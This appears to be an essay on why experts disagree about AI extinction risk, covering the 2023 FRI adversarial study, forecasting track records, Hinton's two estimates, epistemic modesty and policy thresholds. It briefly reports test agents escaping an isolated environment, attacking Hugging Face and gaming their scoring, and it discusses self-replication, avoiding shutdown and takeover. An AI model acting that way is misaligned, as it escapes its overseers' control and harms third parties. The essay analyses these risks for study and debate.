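The tournament's participants had many subjects to cover, and some had hardly encountered arguments about AI and extinction before. Perhaps they would have converged if they had understood each other better. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

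Eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were all experts on the subject. They were put forward by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The other eleven, the "sceptics", were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Their central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for a million years, fewer than a million people remained or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

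| Median answer or amount | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

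They finished very close to the dam engineers' 20% and 0.1%. The concerned group's estimates moved slightly, but the sceptics' arguments had little to do with it. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they had done so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The first was that people hadn't engaged properly or had misunderstood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since everyone spent at least 25 hours on the project and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

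The second was that the two groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to name events that would settle much of their dispute by 2030. They looked for questions about such events, called cruxes in the study, and estimated how each possible answer would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would reassure the concerned group. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

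Rosenberg and colleagues also give an example of how much the answer to a fairly informative question might change someone's forecast. A sceptic who starts at 1% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, he will go up to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, he will go down to 0.4%. Even at 3.4%, he would still be far below the concerned group.

The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group was most interested in research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and evidence of an AI harmfully seeking power in the real world. Neither group would have learned much from most of AI's economic effects or from many measures of its abilities.

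Something like the evidence the sceptics asked for has since appeared. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that, according to METR and another research group, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test would score them and get around it. The incident doesn't clearly answer the question about METR, because breaking out of a test isn't the same as surviving and spreading while people try to shut a system down. It also happened after FRI's 2026 panel had answered, so the panel's figures don't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

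The third explanation, that the groups had different long-run expectations, fitted better. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics expected this four centuries later.

The two groups' forecasts were closest when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of harms, including the death of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%. If a sceptic spreads that 30% evenly over the thousand years, only about 2% falls before 2100, and most of that could be for harms short of extinction. So two people can be almost equally worried about AI in the long run and still give very different figures for this century. Because the question changed both the period and the harms, it can't show how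 much each change narrowed the gap.

Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the dispute often reflected a broader difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group emphasised that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and the large mammals there died out. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

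The study had 22 participants, so it can only suggest how common these differences are. FRI also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so their views are much further apart than those of two typical AI researchers. But the study does show that people can understand each other's arguments, spend weeks on them, and still hardly change their minds.

### Whether the record favours either side

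In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a first check on the tournament's forecasts, covering 38 of its 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. If one side had forecast the near future much better, that would have been a reason to trust it more about the rest of the century, and the independence principle would have allowed both sides to use that reason.

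They weren't equally accurate about AI. Both groups underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters did so more.

| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability AI experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
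| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results together are only slightly stronger evidence for the experts' way of forecasting AI than one of them would be, because all four came from the same surprise, that AI systems improved faster than almost anyone expected. If they had been independent, someone who began with no preference could have multiplied the ratios and favoured the experts' way by about 65 to 1. The experts were also surprised, since they gave these results an average probability of about 25%.

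The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but the experts overestimated it by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were closer to the truth only about AI. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, although two questions about climate are too few to show this.

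FRI found no significant relationship between how accurate people had been on the 38 questions and how much risk they expected by 2100. This isn't very surprising, because someone can correctly predict how well an AI will do at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Few of the questions concerned AI, so they were also a weak test of judgement about it. The next large set of answers will come in 2030.

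The check gives some support to combining opinions, at least for short-run questions. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a large improvement. But it did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no trend to extend.

New evidence can move experts and superforecasters in the same direction even when arguments don't. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Both groups had raised their expectations in the previous nine months, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

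### What the disagreement is about

Some people seem to hold their views because they don't know the arguments. In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. But that could be because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Ignorance also can't explain why FRI's sceptics, who studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours, kept their estimates of the risk near 0.1%.

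Definitions account for part of the gap too. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group said 32% and the sceptics said 1%. The concerned group's figure was therefore 32 times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for their final figures on the stricter definition of existential catastrophe. The remaining gap is still far too large to be a misunderstanding over words.

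Different forecasts of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement about catastrophe. In 2026, FRI's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress before 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Suppose two people accept those figures and assume progress will be either slow or rapid, but one thinks the chance of rapid progress is 20% and the other thinks it is 80%. Their overall estimates will be 3.6% and 8.4%, so a fourfold difference in the chance of rapid progress only slightly more than doubles the estimate. In the 2023 study, the two groups also gave almost the same probability that highly capable AI would arrive by 2100, and they disagreed mostly about what would happen after it arrived.

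*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports a similar pattern in interviews with 25 AI researchers. They largely agreed that AI would get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI research, but they disagreed about what would happen once AI systems could develop new ones on their own. The sample is small, and the researchers may have found it easier to agree about the next few steps because they could already see the first of them happening.

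The best-supported causes of the disagreement are different starting points, different methods, and too little evidence to decide between them. The engineers had to choose which old dams their dam resembled. Similarly, the sceptics compared advanced AI with earlier periods of change, which people survived, while the concerned group compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Neither comparison is silly, and nobody has a set of past cases that would show which is better.

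Different attitudes to long arguments can then turn moderate disagreements about each step into an enormous one about the conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, such as AI systems becoming far more capable than people, acquiring harmful goals and escaping control. Someone who gives each step a 72.5% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at 20%. Someone who gives each step 26% ends up at 0.12%. His figure for each step is a little more than a third of hers, but his final estimate is less than a hundredth of hers. If she convinced him that one step was certain, his estimate would rise only to about 0.5%. FRI's participants didn't reach their figures this way, but the example shows how each side could win an occasional argument and leave the gap almost unchanged.

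Values seem to matter less, at least for the estimates. Many of the sceptics found their own figures worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The studies provide less information about motives. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that factors unrelated to the evidence may have influenced people's views, but they didn't measure those factors. Recruitment could matter too, since FRI found its concerned participants through a network of people who care about the subject.

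There was clearer evidence of social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw such a change as a sign of important new evidence, and weren't just anxious to fit in. That would be a sensible reason to follow a peer. But the same participants had just spent eight weeks with eleven capable people who held the opposite view, and had treated their disagreement as hardly any evidence.

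## How the dispute over AI risk uses other people's opinions and the size of the danger

The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave their opponents' disagreement almost no weight. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, says he gives other people's disagreement a lot of weight. At a Q&A with METR in June 2024, he said he thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He said an estimate that took account of the opinions of everyone he knew would be about 10% to 20%.

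### Hinton's two estimates

The higher figure is Hinton's own estimate, based on the arguments alone. The lower one is his all-things-considered estimate, which also counts other people's opinions. Suppose his own estimate is exactly 50% and he takes everyone else's to be 5%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. To reach 15%, he would have given his own opinion a weight of about 22% if he took a weighted average, or about 41% if he averaged the odds geometrically. Either way, he moved much further toward other people's opinions than people in experiments on advice usually do.

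It isn't obvious whether Hinton adjusted his estimate too much or too little. Giving equal weight to each of a hundred independent peers would have brought it close to 5%. But the people he knows aren't a random sample of experts. Some are former students and colleagues who may have started worrying because he did, so counting their opinions as well as his own could partly count his own twice.

Deferring to other experts before publishing an estimate can also mislead someone who later averages the published estimates. Suppose one researcher's own estimate is 50% and nine others' are 5%, which makes the average 9.5%. The worried researcher defers to the others and publishes 9.5%, while they publish their own estimates. A newcomer who averages the ten published figures gets about 5.5%, because her averaging discounts the worried researcher's opinion a second time. If all ten had moved to the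 average before publishing, she would see ten identical estimates and not learn that the original ones differed tenfold.

Writers can also quote whichever figure suits them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" without the lower figure he gave in the same answer. News reports usually give only the lower one. The higher figure reflects how the arguments look to Hinton himself. The lower one is his best guess after taking other people's opinions into account, so averaging it with those opinions would count them twice.

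Hinton's latest figure, from October 2026, is still 10% to 20%, but he has used that range for several outcomes. It is the chance that AI systems take over in Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, the chance of catastrophic harm in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, and the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the Austrian news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. In September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps within a decade, was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that assuming 1% would be very foolish, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. A careful forecaster would give these outcomes different probabilities, since a takeover needn't kill everyone and most of the danger might come after the next ten years.

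*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, summarises an interview in which Hinton said that he wasn't predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Because he doesn't intend his number as a careful estimate, it is useful as a warning but poorly suited to averaging with other people's estimates. His approach also sets a bad example. A speaker who expects listeners to halve whatever he says has a reason to say 40% when he means 20%, and listeners who suspect this will discount him further.

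### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis defended something close to Hinton's practice in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He argued that people should adopt the view that a suitably weighted group of experts and peers would reach, counting their own opinion as just one of the group's. They can still form their own views and argue for them, as long as they keep those views separate from what they would bet on. This is roughly the equal weight view applied to a whole field, so it depends on knowing who belongs to the field.

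In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, Aryeh Englander, whose doctoral research concerned risks from advanced AI, put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years at between 5% and 95%. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome if it arrived at between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two ranges gives anything from 0.005% to 90%, which includes the estimates of both groups in the 2023 study and of nearly everyone else. He didn't trust his own view, because it kept changing with whatever he was reading and people who knew far more than he did disagreed with it, but he couldn't tell whom to trust instead.

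Englander said he would give a lot of weight to the opinion of a person with clear expertise who had carefully considered the opposing arguments, particularly if that person disagreed with close associates. Hearing that somebody at MIRI agreed with Yudkowsky would hardly affect him. He also gave weight to concessions, and thought that many sceptics, read closely, granted much of what the worried side claimed. He would accept an argument about AI itself only if it came with an explanation of why the experts on the other side hadn't properly considered it.

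Most of these tests satisfy the independence principle. One can check whether a researcher disagrees with her friends without first deciding who is right about AI. It is harder to judge whether she has carefully considered the other side, because each side tends to think that anyone who understood its arguments would accept them.

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that experts can stay wrong for years when nobody who could correct the mistake would gain by doing so. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. A few economists he trusted had said so, and the bank's governors had little to gain personally from changing it. When new leadership loosened the policy, he took the results as vindication.

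A bad incentive is a legitimate reason to discount an expert, because people can identify it without relying on their own answer to the disputed question. But one success doesn't show how often a person who overrules experts is right, and people remember their successes. The argument about incentives is also weak against the sceptics in the 2023 study. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters, who generally have nothing to sell and whose reputations depend on being accurate.

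Yudkowsky has another answer to people who ask how he can be sure he isn't a crank. He wrote in 2006 that even though a dreamer can't tell that he is dreaming, someone who is awake may still be able to tell that she is awake. Kelly said much the same about a peer who has read the evidence correctly. The point is sound, but it doesn't help two people who disagree when each feels sure of having read the evidence correctly.

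### Whose opinions count

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but many have never studied the arguments about catastrophe. Only 21% of the experts in Field's 2025 survey had heard of instrumental convergence. People who expect a technology to end badly may also be less likely to spend their careers building it. Safety researchers know the arguments, but, as Englander points out, they entered the field because they were worried about AI, and working in it may have biased them further. Superforecasters have the best general forecasting records, but mostly on short-run questions, and they underestimated recent AI progress even more than the experts did.

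If many AI safety researchers are worried about AI, they may have learned something worrying from their research, or worried people may be more likely to enter the field. We can't tell which by counting them. Philosophy has a similar problem. In surveys, about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with fewer than 20% of philosophers in general. The specialists may have learned something from their subject, or believers may be keener to study it, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

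People can be peers on one part of the question and not on another. A machine-learning researcher may be excellent at judging whether the next system will plan better, but no better than a historian at judging whether governments would react in time. Englander considered breaking the question into parts for a similar reason, but worried that someone who misunderstood the parts would end up more confused.

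Looking at people who change their minds might avoid the problem of selection, since they aren't simply repeating what their group believes. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes an apparent case, that of Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. However, Christiano was never a sceptic. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book quotes him in 2023 giving a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His warning is therefore better evidence that the danger is close than that sceptics are changing their minds.

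Shared background further complicates counting expert opinions. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for related work on neural networks. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs. Hinton and Bengio are both alarmed about AI, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. LeCun had much the same training but thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely. The three are peers by any ordinary standard, and they have had decades to learn how the others think.

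Both sides also accuse each other of having financial motives. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train many of the most advanced AI systems. He said of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton replied that Huang wants to sell more chips. The investor Michael Burry instead suspects the heads of AI companies. He thinks they may be talking about doom to hide slowing progress or to raise their companies' share prices before going public, according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*.

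If Huang would have denied the danger whatever the evidence showed, his denial is not evidence of either safety or danger. The same applies to a company head who would have warned of extinction regardless. We learn more from people who give something up to speak, as Hinton did when he left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, though their sacrifice mainly shows that they are sincere.

Huang and Hinton may also disagree less than they appear to. Huang said there was no chance that AI would destroy the world by 2030, whereas Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% usually covers a much longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, but 5% by 2100. Someone could round the first figure down to zero and still be very worried about the second.

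### What a divided field shows

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the disagreement is itself a bad sign. They infer that AI is an immature field, because experts in a mature technical field don't usually disagree this much about how a machine will behave. They add that AI companies can grow more and more capable systems without understanding how they work, so the field's immaturity is not the sign of safety it often is elsewhere. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about the basics.

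This is a good reason not to find the lack of agreement comforting. Whether the disagreement should also make someone more afraid depends on what they expected. Suppose a reader would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if experts were unanimously alarmed, 10% if they were divided and 1% if they were unanimously calm. If she had thought calm was 60% likely, division 30% and alarm 10%, her estimate before finding out would be 8.6%, and learning that experts are divided should raise it slightly, to 10%. If she had thought alarm and division were each 40% likely and calm 20%, her estimate would be about 24%, and learning the same thing should lower it to 10%.

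Their comparison with the Manhattan Project is also uneven. They suppose that practically all the project's scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe, but that question was easy because thermonuclear weapons are designed to destroy things. AI experts disagree about a different question, whether people could lose control of systems designed for other purposes.

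Yudkowsky and Soares say that the division among experts doesn't prove their case, and they advise readers to weigh the arguments and treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought. The arguments are worth examining, but readers who examine them will have one more opinion to add to the experts', probably formed in much less time. The sceptics in the 2023 study also weighed the arguments and remained unconvinced.

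### How certain a sceptic has to be

Some people think the size of the danger puts a heavier burden on those who would dismiss it. In 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI was already doing. The philosopher Huw Price and his colleague Matthew Connolly criticised the editorial, and Price then developed the argument alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

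Price borrows two comparisons from Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it doesn't miss a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts fewer innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing a threat to everyone alive would be a far worse mistake than wrongly taking one seriously. So Price thinks anyone who dismisses the threat, even an AI expert, needs a very strong case. He takes no side on how likely the threat is.

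He reckons that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Even an estimated extinction risk of one in 10,000 would be a thousand times over that limit.

Price's cautionary example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were about right. Price notes that the engineers who warned about Challenger had also designed the part that failed. The AI dispute has prominent experts on both sides and no comparable record of outcomes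 to test their estimates against.

His argument is convincing about what deserves attention, since even a small chance of extinction would justify studying it. He also asks whether sceptics have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong, which is a good question about what to believe. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk at one in 10 million. If there is a 1% chance that her argument contains a mistake, and the risk would be 5% if it did, her overall estimate should be about 0.05%, which is 5,000 times her original figure. She would have to make the same correction if the argument were about something harmless, although high stakes make the correction more important.

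The low bar doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious person forecasting toll income assumes that half the expected number of cars will cross, while a cautious engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected number. Both may expect the same traffic.

The low bar also doesn't show which precautions to take. Bengio has said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be "not acceptable" (reported in Fortune, 2025). But reducing one danger may increase another. LeCun told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that he thinks "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, because AI will come to control what people read and hear. Strict licensing might concentrate AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. If that would also be a catastrophe, Price's principle requires us to take it seriously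 too, but doesn't determine which of the two matters more.

### Whether the numbers can support a policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids using observations and physics. AI forecasters have no comparable record or theory, so they must rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor are not reassured by forecasters' good records on everyday questions, because such questions are a poor test of skill at forecasting very rare events. They also argue that a government restricting people's freedom must give those people reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not meet this standard.

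Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But a government that decides against a precaution is also relying on a guess, that the danger is too small to justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments should act, and favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

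Such policies could include some that people worried about AI want. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 trillion, a little over four years of the world's output. Suppose also that mandatory testing of advanced systems would cost $5 billion and prevent one catastrophe in a hundred, and that a long halt to development would cost $20 trillion and prevent nine in ten.

| Policy | Worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above | Sceptics in the 2023 study (0.12%) | Concerned group (20%) |
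|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | 0.1% | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| A long halt | about 4.4% | No | Yes |

These costs and effects are invented, and real ones would be about as hard to estimate as the risk. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than losing four years' output should also use a larger loss, which would lower both thresholds. But Price could be right about a case like this, and so could Narayanan and Kapoor. The sceptics' estimate, though low, doesn't rule out testing, while the concerned group's high estimate has too little support to justify a halt to people who don't share it.

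Experts who agree on the probability of catastrophe might still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a single figure hides what the speaker expects people to do about the danger. One person might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% however governments respond. Another might put it at 38% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and think they are equally likely to do either. Both people's overall estimate is 20%, but only the second has any reason to want governments to act.

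### Waiting for scientists to agree

In June 2023, Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher who doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival, published a recorded conversation with Hinton. They agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus about the risks, as climate scientists largely had about global warming, so that governments could make good policy. Both thought that AI models understand the world, and they suggested developing a common view on technical questions like this one.

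Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported for the Associated Press that more than three years later there was still no consensus on how likely a catastrophe was. Starting with technical questions was sensible, because researchers can test some of them. A shared probability of extinction would mean much less if scientists reached it because governments wanted one. Climate scientists had decades of measurements to agree about, but the IPCC's agreed range for sea-level rise in 2007 still left out an important danger.

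Some worried experts also claim more agreement than exists. Fortune quoted Hinton as saying that nearly all experts put the chance of a takeover between 1% and 99%. LeCun evidently puts it below 1%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median AI researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". He was referring to AI Impacts' survey, which asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so someone who expected everybody to survive under the control of machines could have given the same answer.

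In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Hinton and Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Consensus would be required to lift the ban but not to impose it. This rule resembles requiring all five laboratories to agree before any of them publishes a dangerous method, and it makes sense if building superintelligence too early would be far worse than building it too late.

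The rule would give a lot of power to whoever counts as a scientist. If "broad" meant 90%, eleven doubters out of a hundred could keep the ban in place indefinitely. People keen to build superintelligence might leave the field once it was illegal, so those who remained would be more cautious on average. AI companies could try to shift the balance the other way by funding more researchers. The statement is only a sentence long and doesn't specify how to measure agreement.

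The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, doesn't try to give a single probability. Its 2026 edition drew on advice from more than 100 independent experts. According to Veiga, it describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous", and finds that existing systems showed early signs of some of the relevant abilities but not enough to cause a loss of control. Reporting this ambiguity is more honest than giving a compromise figure that few of the experts believe. But "ambiguous" could mean that most experts are unsure, or that they are confident in opposite conclusions, and a government might respond differently to each. The edition also came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

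### Slowing down without agreeing on the odds

In September 2026, several people who disagree about the odds supported slower development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then backed calls to pace the most advanced work, NDTV Profit reports, as did Elon Musk.

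| Person | Chance of disaster | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome | Slower development, with more work on safeguards |
| Elon Musk | Around 20% | Slower development |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% on his own estimate | Slower development and mandatory testing |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Near certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Nobody building it |
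| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Avoiding centralised control of AI |
| Jensen Huang | 0% by 2030 | Continued rapid development |

The two dam engineers could sign the same recommendation because they knew it meant lowering the water. "Slower development" is much vaguer, and people who agree on it could easily vote against each other's bills. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries which broke limits on computing power should have their data centres "destroyed by air strike", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton supports a plan, backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, for mandatory tests, independent evaluation and shared international standards, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026). He also complains that AI companies say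 they want regulation but oppose almost any particular proposal.

Competition may also explain some of the agreement. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so its head might want everyone to slow down even if he thinks the danger is modest. Altman and Hassabis also spoke after Amodei, so their support is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view separately.

LeCun thinks any estimate of the risk is a wild guess, but he has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, and lists of such estimates usually record his as below 0.01%. If Hinton treated LeCun as his only peer and averaged 0.01% with his own 50%, he would get about 25%. If he used the geometric mean of their odds instead, he would get about 1%. With the invented costs above, either figure would justify mandatory testing, but only 25% would justify a long halt. LeCun's dissent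 therefore matters most for the costliest proposals, which he also expects to do harm.
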